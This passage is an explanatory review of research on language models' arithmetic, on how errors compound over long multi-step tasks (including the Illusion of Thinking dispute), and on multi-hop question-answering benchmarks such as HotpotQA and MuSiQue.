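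These experiments show how a learner behaves when it can only match familiar pieces. Multiplication also has a rule to learn, and larger models may be learning more of it. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested seven sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on products up to 99 × 99. The correlation between how often a product appears in a large collection of web text and whether the model gets it right fell from 0.27 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest.

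Part of that fall is a statistical effect of the largest model making so few mistakes, only 141 on 9,801 products. Even if every mistake fell on the rarest products, its correlation could reach only about 0.21, compared with about 0.86 for the smallest model. As a share of these maximums, the correlation fell from roughly 31% to 18%, so frequency still mattered for the largest model, but less than for the smallest.

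Sato also found that larger models' wrong answers were more often off by a multiple of ten, up to 100. For 34 × 29, which is 986, one model answered 1,006, as if it had mishandled a carry. But a model can get the last digit and rough size right from surface patterns alone, and its errors will then be of this kind. Carries also hurt the accuracy of larger models more, relative to their accuracy on other products. This is more convincing evidence that they follow a procedure, because it would be odd if they were looking up memorised answers.

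### School mathematics with distractions

A stronger test is to train a model from scratch, so that researchers know exactly what is in its training data. Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu did this in 2024 with iGSM, a generator of artificial school math problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and asks for one of them. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

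In the following example, the task is to find how many backpacks Central High has. School daypacks and messenger backpacks both count as backpacks, and the school's only classrooms are film studios.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daypacks per dance studio | stated | 17 | Yes |
| Messenger backpacks per film studio | stated | 13 | Yes |
| Film studios at Central High | 17 + 13 = 30 | 7 | Yes |
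| Daypacks per film studio | 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 | 9 | Yes |
| All backpacks per film studio | 9 + 13 | 22 | Yes |
| Film studios at Riverview High | 5 × (22 + 17) = 195 | 11 | No |
| Backpacks at Central High | 7 × 22 = 154 | 16 | The answer |
| Dance studios at Riverview High | 22 + 13 + 9 + 16 = 60 | 14 | No |

The irrelevant quantities are hard to spot because the problem describes them in the same kind of sentence as the relevant ones and puts the sentences in random order. The number of film studios at Riverview High is irrelevant, but it is a tempting distraction because the solver can calculate it before reaching the answer. No sentence defines some of the necessary quantities, such as the total number of backpacks in a film studio, so the solver has to infer them from the categories.

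The main model was a 12-layer version of GPT-2. The training solutions included only the necessary steps, in a valid order. One model trained on problems with up to 15 operations and was tested on up to 23, and another trained on up to 21 and was tested on up to 32. They solved about 99% of new problems within the trained range, but their accuracy fell to around 80% on the hardest of the longer problems. They almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity.

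Memorised solutions can't explain these results. Problems with 21 operations alone have at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, even without counting differences in names and numbers, and the researchers kept the patterns in the training and test sets separate. The models did recombine familiar single operations, but following a procedure also involves doing that.

The researchers also looked for a plan inside the network. They froze its weights and trained a simple classifier, with a small adjustment to the input, to predict from the network's internal values whether a given quantity was needed to answer the question. At the end of the question, before the model wrote any of its solution, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time for problems with 15 operations and 94.7% for those with 23. The network also held information about which quantities depended on which, including quantities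 irrelevant to the question.

A classifier can find information that a network never uses, so its accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model followed a plan. The model's mistakes are better evidence. When the model calculated an unnecessary quantity, the classifier had wrongly marked that quantity as necessary in half to five sixths of cases, depending on the test. Many wrong solutions went wrong when the model tried to calculate a quantity before its inputs were ready, and the model's internal values often contained the same mistake.

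These results contradict any general claim that transformers can't learn to organise a multi-step calculation. But the models were small, the problems were set in an artificial world, and the longest test problems had only about one and a half times as many operations as the longest training problems. Unlike ordinary web text, the training data also contained millions of short, orderly solutions.

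### Why multiplication is hard to learn

A transformer can fail at multiplication even when the numbers are no longer than those it was trained on. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four digits, with one token per digit, and it still got three-digit by three-digit products wrong.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) found a likely reason by training small networks on four-digit by four-digit products. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network got fewer than 1% of products right, and a twelve-layer one did no better. The two-layer network soon learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later the third from last, but it never learned the four in the middle. As in the path-star task, the network learned the easy rules and then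 made no progress on the difficult part.

The same two-layer network reached 100% when its training examples started with written working, which was removed a little at each stage until only the question and answer remained. It also reached 99% without any written working when an extra training signal made it predict the running total in each column, such as 8, 44, 90, 78 and 25 for 672 × 384. The network was therefore large enough to solve these problems, but it didn't learn to do so from answers alone.

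The network trained on examples whose written working was gradually removed had learned to do much of the calculation internally. Its first layer combined pairs of input digits and stored the results at different positions in the text. Its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer. The network can't have been recalling answers, because it was trained on only 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of the 81 million possible products. However, the calculation it had learned worked only for numbers of one length.

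Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, since a middle digit of the product depends on inputs far apart in the text. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from how the numbers are laid out, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged binary numbers in a grid so that each step involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and repeating it gave correct answers in every test up to 4,096 bits. Five other kinds of network, including transformers, also learned the step perfectly but failed when repeating it.

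This supports the view that the procedure is simple, but the small network's grid already contained the product of every pair of bits, and its training supplied the correct result of each step. A language model that reads two numbers in a line of text has to organise the calculation itself.

Standard transformers can also learn to solve larger problems than those they were first trained on. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) repeatedly had models answer slightly harder problems and trained them on their own answers. This took a model from 16-digit to 100-digit addition. It also worked for multiplication with written steps, but only when the researchers filtered the answers by length and majority vote, because mistakes otherwise built up over successive rounds. The sharp drop in GPT-3's accuracy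 therefore reflects how it was trained, not a fixed limit of transformers.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Current models do much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, especially if they can write out their reasoning. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct products, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets.

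| Model | Long reasoning | Little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% (8,749) | 14.2% (21) |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% (5,789) | 18.2% (22) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.6% (6,921) | 20.2% (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% (11,901) | 20.6% (101) |

The prompts forbade calculators and code, but Kreitner and colleagues couldn't confirm that the commercial models obeyed.

In June 2026, an informal test called *LLM Mental Math* (2025) gave models seven multiplication problems, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that one in May 2025, but the test then compared answers with a rounded value and would have marked the exact answer wrong. The product is also a well-known curiosity that a model could have memorised.

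Multiplying without written steps is still difficult for models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right this way, but even frontier models can't do five-digit products. Sato tested every product in order of size and found that GPT-5.2, answering directly, made no mistakes up to 126 × 126. It then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of the correct answer, 10,414.

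### What remains of the claim

The original findings still describe models trained mainly on questions and answers well. These models learn the outer digits from simple regularities and may never learn the middle ones. The 82.3% result is also still a useful warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the working above it is correct. The broader suggestion that transformers can't master such tasks is less well supported, because small networks have since learned the required calculations with better training.

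When a model writes out every step, the distinction between matching familiar pieces and following a procedure is partly a matter of definition. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so a model can't have memorised most of their products. But each step of the school method, such as 6 × 8 + 7, is small enough to be familiar. A model that picks the right familiar step each time and copies the right numbers into it is following the procedure, and its accuracy on long products depends on how often it makes a mistake in doing so.

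## How errors accumulate over many steps

A model that can do every step of a task individually may still fail the whole task, because a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. A formula relates the accuracy of one step to the number of steps a model can complete, but it rests on three assumptions about errors, and experiments have found exceptions to all of them.

### The constant-error model

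Suppose a task has t necessary steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p³, and all of them with probability pᵗ. The *horizon length* is the number of steps at which this probability falls below a chosen level, usually one half. Setting pᵗ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

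t = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p).

For p = 0.99, this is −0.6931 ÷ −0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, it is about 693. The table rounds horizons up to whole steps.

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 3 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 224 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,932 | 2,232 |

When errors are rare, the horizon at one half (the number of steps at which the chance of having made no error falls to 50%) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the horizon about ten times longer, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues warn that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. The AI researcher Yann LeCun drew a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions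 in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing one token at a time).

### Two bounds and their premises

Dziri and colleagues developed the same idea into two propositions. One covers tasks that combine n separate applications of a function, as when a person multiplies a number by each digit of another and adds up the results. Each application goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the combining step is perfect. Wrong parts can occasionally still combine into the right answer, and c is an upper limit on how often they do. The chance of a wrong final answer is then greater than

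(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ).

As n grows, this approaches 1 − c, which is close to 1 if such coincidences are rare.

The other proposition covers a function applied n times in a row, each time to its own last result. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n applications. There are two ways to be right: the previous result was right and the model made no new error, or the previous result was wrong and the model got back on course, which happens with probability at most r. Therefore

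sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + r × (1 − sₙ₋₁).

This upper limit falls exponentially towards r ÷ (r + ε). Dziri and colleagues argue that r is usually far smaller than ε, because a solver working from a wrong value would reach the right one only by luck. That would put the long-run success rate near zero.

That leaves out a solver that notices its mistakes. The table treats r as an exact rate and sets ε at 1%.

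| Chance per step of repairing a wrong result (r) | Right after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 9% | 93% | 90% | 90% |

A solver that repairs only one in eleven wrong results at each step is still right about 90% of the time, however long the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a three-state model to reach a similar conclusion, that success on long runs depends mainly on how often the system detects and repairs its errors.

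The propositions show how quickly success declines if the error rate is constant, errors are independent and recovery is rare. They also apply to any other solver with a fixed error rate, including a person working by hand. They don't explain why a transformer's error rate would be high or why training couldn't reduce it.

If errors are dependent, the success rate of long runs can be higher or lower than pᵗ. Suppose half of all runs never contain an error and the other half have a 2% error rate per step. The average error rate at the first step is 1%, but more than half of the runs are still perfect after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.004% if every run had a 1% error rate. If one error makes the next more likely, however, a solver that repairs some mistakes can still make new ones faster than it repairs them.

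### Planting mistakes in the history

To measure how the error rate changes, Sinha and colleagues used the running-sum task described earlier, which requires no recall or planning. They tested seven open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and were not allowed to write out steps.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, the share would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, while a drop to 50% in 15 turns corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95.5%. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

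The difficulty came from combining the operations. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers without keeping a total, and at adding two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep a total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the constant-rate assumption. The cause could be the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error did not itself count against the model.

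With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Very large models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 lost almost no accuracy. But all these models did worse as the number of errors in the history increased, and being larger did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. Their likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the same way it began, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

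The planted errors make this much stronger evidence than a correlation, because in ordinary runs a difficult problem can cause both an early mistake and a later one without the first causing the second. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a related pattern in long answers, where the correctness of the earlier parts affected the later parts independently of length.

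How often self-conditioning matters in practice is less certain. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. They looked for failures in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes, which can also happen for other reasons.

### What written thinking changes

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of errors. But the set-up also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. They may have stayed accurate because they didn't use those answers, rather than because they could use them without being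 affected by the errors.

Simpler remedies were less reliable. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't remove self-conditioning. Asking models to check their previous total sometimes helped at first, but the checks used up space and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This method suits a running sum, which depends only on the last total, but it would fail in a task that needs information from much earlier turns.

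Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With thinking, the 2025 models reached these lengths:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

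Under the constant-rate model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. These are only rough equivalents, because a model can add a list in any order, or in groups, and can check its work before answering. To test steps that are harder to do in parallel, Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with chains of 2 × 2 matrices. Models that didn't write out their steps couldn't multiply even two matrices, and thinking helped substantially here too.

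### Some error rates rise and others don't

Even a constant error rate per step makes the success rate fall over a long task, so a falling success rate doesn't by itself show that a model is getting worse. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, therefore measured the chance of an error at each step, separately for different parts of a task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed 400 records in a row. For each one it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before.

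In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed roughly stable, though it may have risen slightly. Its error rate for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Part of that rise came from the task's design, since a code can reappear after a gap of 300 steps only late in the run. The model was no worse late in the run at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. But it reported new codes as old ones 39 times in the second half of the run, compared with once in the first. A single error rate for the whole task would hide these differences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes an error rate that increases steadily with depth, but finds that the extra losses are modest over the 60 steps it measured.

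Serval also tested recovery by adding ten to the count in the model's own previous answer at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high when checked 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept correctly adding 1 to a wrong number, which is a propagation error, whereas self-conditioning makes new local errors more likely. When each later message included the true count, the model corrected itself within one or two steps.

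The model's perfect counting also failed when irrelevant text was inserted before each record, with errors in all 20 runs. In a follow-up that kept the irrelevant text, an exact reminder of the count before each record prevented counting errors in all 20 runs. These results come from one small model with thinking off, so they are better evidence of how errors persist than of how often current models make them.

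### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public argument about what failures on long tasks mean. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size:

- In *Tower of Hanoi*, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
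- In *Checker Jumping*, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In *River Crossing*, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In *Blocks World*, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. On easy puzzles, models without thinking did as well as those with thinking, or better. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. For Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

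The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, even though most had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on how reasoning models use extra computation. R1 and o3-mini behaved similarly on DeepRD's large graphs.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that long solutions don't fit within the output limit. At ten tokens per move, a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs about 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues then removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

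But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens for the final list of moves, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the token limit. The comment suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list but not a wrong move near its beginning, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

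Two later Tower of Hanoi experiments are also evidence against output length as the main cause. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, always starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) set a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached it.

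Lawsen correctly objected that some of the original River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Those with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the tests counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew these cases. They point out that models were already failing with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited River Crossing to solvable puzzles, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 actor-agent pairs across in a boat for four. That puzzle is long but easy, because two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats for 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which require splitting up pairs. In River Crossing, choosing the moves was harder than carrying out many of them.

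Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran few trials, but the success is unsurprising because the program is well known. The result is evidence that the models had learned the method, but it doesn't test whether they could carry it out for hundreds of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning without tools.

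Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt and found that models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same problem size. They interpret this as a failure to follow logical steps. For Tower of Hanoi, the result fits Sinha and colleagues' view that the models had the plan but failed to execute it. A model that already had the method would gain little from seeing it in the prompt.

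The same test on Checker Jumping is weaker evidence. The method supplied for that puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search rather than follow a fixed list of steps.

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a long answer gives more chances for an unlucky pick. Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for R1, and its performance on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle still collapsed at eight disks. With randomness on, it solved 18.2% of attempts at that size. But there is only one puzzle of each size, and without randomness a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so the test amounts to about one attempt per size. A model can also make mistakes at a steady rate without random sampling.

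A sudden collapse is weak evidence of a fundamental limit in any case, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a constant accuracy of 99% per move, the formula predicts this:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy. They propose that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, whereas an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But their own formula for Tower of Hanoi, p raised to the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting each move right, also predicts an abrupt drop for a solver that follows the right method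 and occasionally slips.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A constant rate would make an error in the first 50 moves equally likely in both cases, so the size of the puzzle must have affected the early moves too.

The main measurements therefore hold for the models of early 2025, which failed on Tower of Hanoi well within their output limits and wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them. The results for River Crossing with six or more pairs do not hold, and neither does the broad conclusion that these models couldn't reason, since mistakes in execution can account for much of the Tower of Hanoi result. It remains unclear why the models wrote less reasoning on the harder puzzles.

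### A few kinds of error

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found that most errors in long solutions occurred at a few kinds of token, so there may be particular weaknesses to repair. They gave four open models seven tasks that can be made longer without otherwise changing, including multiplication, counting objects and parity (whether a number of changes is odd or even), and located the first mistake in each written solution.

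For each task, one or two kinds of error caused most failures and became more common as the number of steps grew, while the combined frequency of the other kinds changed little. In parity problems with 50 actions, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling a wrong name. A model can therefore fail a long calculation mainly because it retrieves the wrong item from the text, much as R1 overlooked arrows in long lists.

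Li and colleagues next examined the network's internal activity at these tokens. Attention in each layer consists of many *heads*, which retrieve information in parallel. Some heads in the later layers of Qwen2.5-7B pass candidate answers towards the output. When the model was about to make a mistake, the two of these heads they examined most closely usually had both the wrong token and the right one among their top candidates.

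The researchers then switched off single heads in earlier layers. In a sample of parity errors, switching off certain heads raised the probability of the correct token by about 0.6 on average. Most predictions that were originally correct stayed correct. This is causal evidence that those heads contributed to the errors. Li and colleagues also hypothesize that longer problems intensify the competition between right and wrong answers.

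The researchers used the finding to correct errors as the model generates text. When the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, a small second model selects three attention heads to switch off, one at a time, and the token is chosen by a vote across the three resulting predictions. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.7% to 48.5%. When the researchers instead supplied the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose to about 61%. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in detecting mistakes, the same ability that determines r in the bound on repeated steps.

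The newer Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 80.5% to 82.1%, partly because it already solved several of the tasks almost perfectly. All four models are small, so the same heads or errors may not matter in the largest models.

### Long tasks in 2026

Recent tests of stronger models mostly use practical tasks, in which a step may include planning and coding as well as execution. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides computer tasks into segments that the model must pass in order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, the gap widened, with overall success rates of 47% and 16%. These figures illustrate compounding but don't test the constant-rate assumption, because each model's average is the sixth root of its overall success rate.

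*LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies the errors AI agents make in long data analyses. Problems specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. The most common of these were *cascade errors*, in which a wrong intermediate result spoils later work. Forgetting earlier information was less common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which the agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from a first mistake.

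Models can still complete long chains of dependent steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model work through MD5, a procedure for producing a short fingerprint of a file, using 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents its result as evidence against pessimism based on pⁿ. Even a 50% chance of finishing 196 steps without error requires about 99.65% accuracy per step.

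The software a model runs in also affects how well it performs over many steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event has to trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score dropped much less when it worked inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI. Such tools let a model run its code and see what went wrong, which may explain the difference.

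## Connecting facts spread across documents

Most tests of connecting facts across documents supply the documents with the question, so the model doesn't have to recall the facts. The questions usually take only two to four hops, which leaves few steps for mistakes to accumulate. A model can still overlook a passage it needs, as DeepSeek R1 overlooked arrows in large graphs. It can also find every passage it needs and fail to combine them.

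### HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA

Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA from links between Wikipedia articles. They showed paid workers the opening paragraphs of two linked articles and asked them to write a question that required both. One worker asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies the member as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on another album names his former band, Malfunkshun.

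In the usual version of the test, a model receives the two paragraphs it needs mixed with eight *distractors*, which cover similar subjects but don't help. In a harder version, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), Ho, Nguyen and colleagues automatically generated the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA by combining question templates with facts from Wikidata. Wikidata is a database that stores facts in a form such as "Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln".

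| Type | Example | The reader's task |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Who is the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land*? | Find the company, then its founder |
| Inference | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | Find his mother, then her father |
| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | Find two dates and compare them |
| Bridge comparison | Which film has the director born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? | Find two directors, then compare their dates of birth |

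The inference questions give no hint of the bridge entity, so the reader has to know that a maternal grandfather is a mother's father. Automatic generation also introduced errors. Ho and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found 8 in which the article didn't match the database.

### Answers from a single passage

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* found that few of HotpotQA's bridge questions needed two hops. It also tested a model that read each paragraph separately and gave the answer from the most promising one, so it could not combine paragraphs. The model's F1 score on HotpotQA was 67, compared with about 70 for the best published system. F1 here is based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

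One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was established to protect. The reader is supposed to learn that the animal is the bonobo, then find its old name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided describes an animal, so the reader can find the name without reading about the reserve. People could take such shortcuts too, scoring 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 when the researchers removed one of the two needed ones.

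Choosing distractors that fooled the one-paragraph model helped at first, lowering its score from 67 to 47, but the score recovered to 60 after the model trained on distractors of the same kind.

### How MuSiQue joins questions

Trivedi and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They took existing single-hop questions and joined two when the answer to one appeared in the other. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" comes from this pair:

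1. Who was the first President of Namibia? Sam Nujoma.
2. Who succeeded Sam Nujoma? Hifikepunye Pohamba.

The researchers then use two filters to check that both parts are necessary. They drop the pair if a model can answer question 1 without any text. They also drop it if a model can pick out Pohamba when question 2 hides the name, "Who succeeded ___?", and comes with the right paragraph and nine distractors, because the model then doesn't need Nujoma. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.

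Longer questions chain several surviving pairs together, and paid workers combine the parts into one natural sentence. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that are needed for other questions, so a model can't recognise the right ones by their style. The training and test questions share no single-hop questions, answers or needed paragraphs.

A model limited to one paragraph scored 32 on MuSiQue, compared with 65 on HotpotQA and 60 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It would have scored 59 on MuSiQue without the filters and 85 with an ordinary random split between training and test questions. Memorisation therefore inflated scores even more than weak distractors did.

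The filters show only that models from 2021 needed both parts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) removed every question that its models could answer with at least one needed document missing. This left only 509 of the 1,165 questions with three or four hops in MuSiQue's development set. The models may have already known some of the missing facts.

Researchers still use MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on the benchmark's 2,417 development questions, and *ConRAG* (2026), which is about inferring relations between entities, uses both MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA.

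### Finding a passage in a large collection

A model that has to search for its documents can fail to find the relevant ones. The bonobo question doesn't contain the word "bonobo", so a search for the question's words misses the paragraph with the answer. The one-paragraph model scored 39 on HotpotQA when it received 500 paragraphs from such a search, and 53 when the researchers added the two needed paragraphs. A model can avoid this problem by completing the first hop and then searching again with the name it found.

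### The position of the needed documents

A model can also overlook a passage that is in its prompt. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) tested this by moving the two documents needed to answer each question among 16 distractors. It divided the 18 positions into a beginning, a middle and an end of six documents each. It used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 multiple-choice questions from NeoQA, a set of news stories about invented events. The main tests used five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families.

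The distance between the two documents made little difference if both stayed in the same third of the list. On MuSiQue, accuracy varied by 1.9 percentage points on average within a third and by 8.3 points between thirds. Ministral-8B got these shares of the MuSiQue questions exactly right:

| Position of the two needed documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both at the beginning | 29.7% |
| Both in the middle | 18.7% |
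| One at the beginning, one in the middle | 21.5% |

Zhang and colleagues call this the "weakest link effect", in which accuracy falls towards the level of the least visible fact. Some fall is unavoidable because the model needs both documents. If it noticed each one independently, accuracy in the split arrangement should be the geometric mean of the other two results, √(29.7 × 18.7), or about 23.6%. The actual accuracy was about two points lower.

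The rule fits their additional tests on 2WikiMultihopQA less well. On compositional questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.6% with both documents at the beginning and 24.8% with both in the middle. With one document in each group, it scored 33.7% when each came first in its group and 24.6% when each came last. The weaker position was in the middle in both of these mixed cases, so having the other document at the very start of the list seems to have offset it.

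### Noticing and combining

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate noticing documents from combining them by adding a sentence to the prompt that named the two documents containing the answer. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points when the documents were at the end of the list and reduced the differences between positions. The models could therefore use many of the documents they had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues point out that the hint also makes combining easier, since the models have two documents to consider instead of 18, so the gain is an upper limit on the effect of noticing.

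Pointing to the wrong documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but did little harm on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a MuSiQue reader needs the first fact to know what to look for next, whereas many NeoQA questions use facts that the reader can find separately, such as two dates. NeoQA's multiple-choice answers may also have limited the harm.

Removing all the distractors is a more direct test. Llama-3.1-8B answered 40% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when given only the two documents it needed, and 23% on average when given all 18. Distractors therefore lowered its accuracy by 17 points, but it still failed on 60% of the questions when there were none. Strict scoring explains part of this, since more lenient scoring would add roughly 8 to 15 points. Overlooked documents explain the effect of position much better than they explain the total number of errors.

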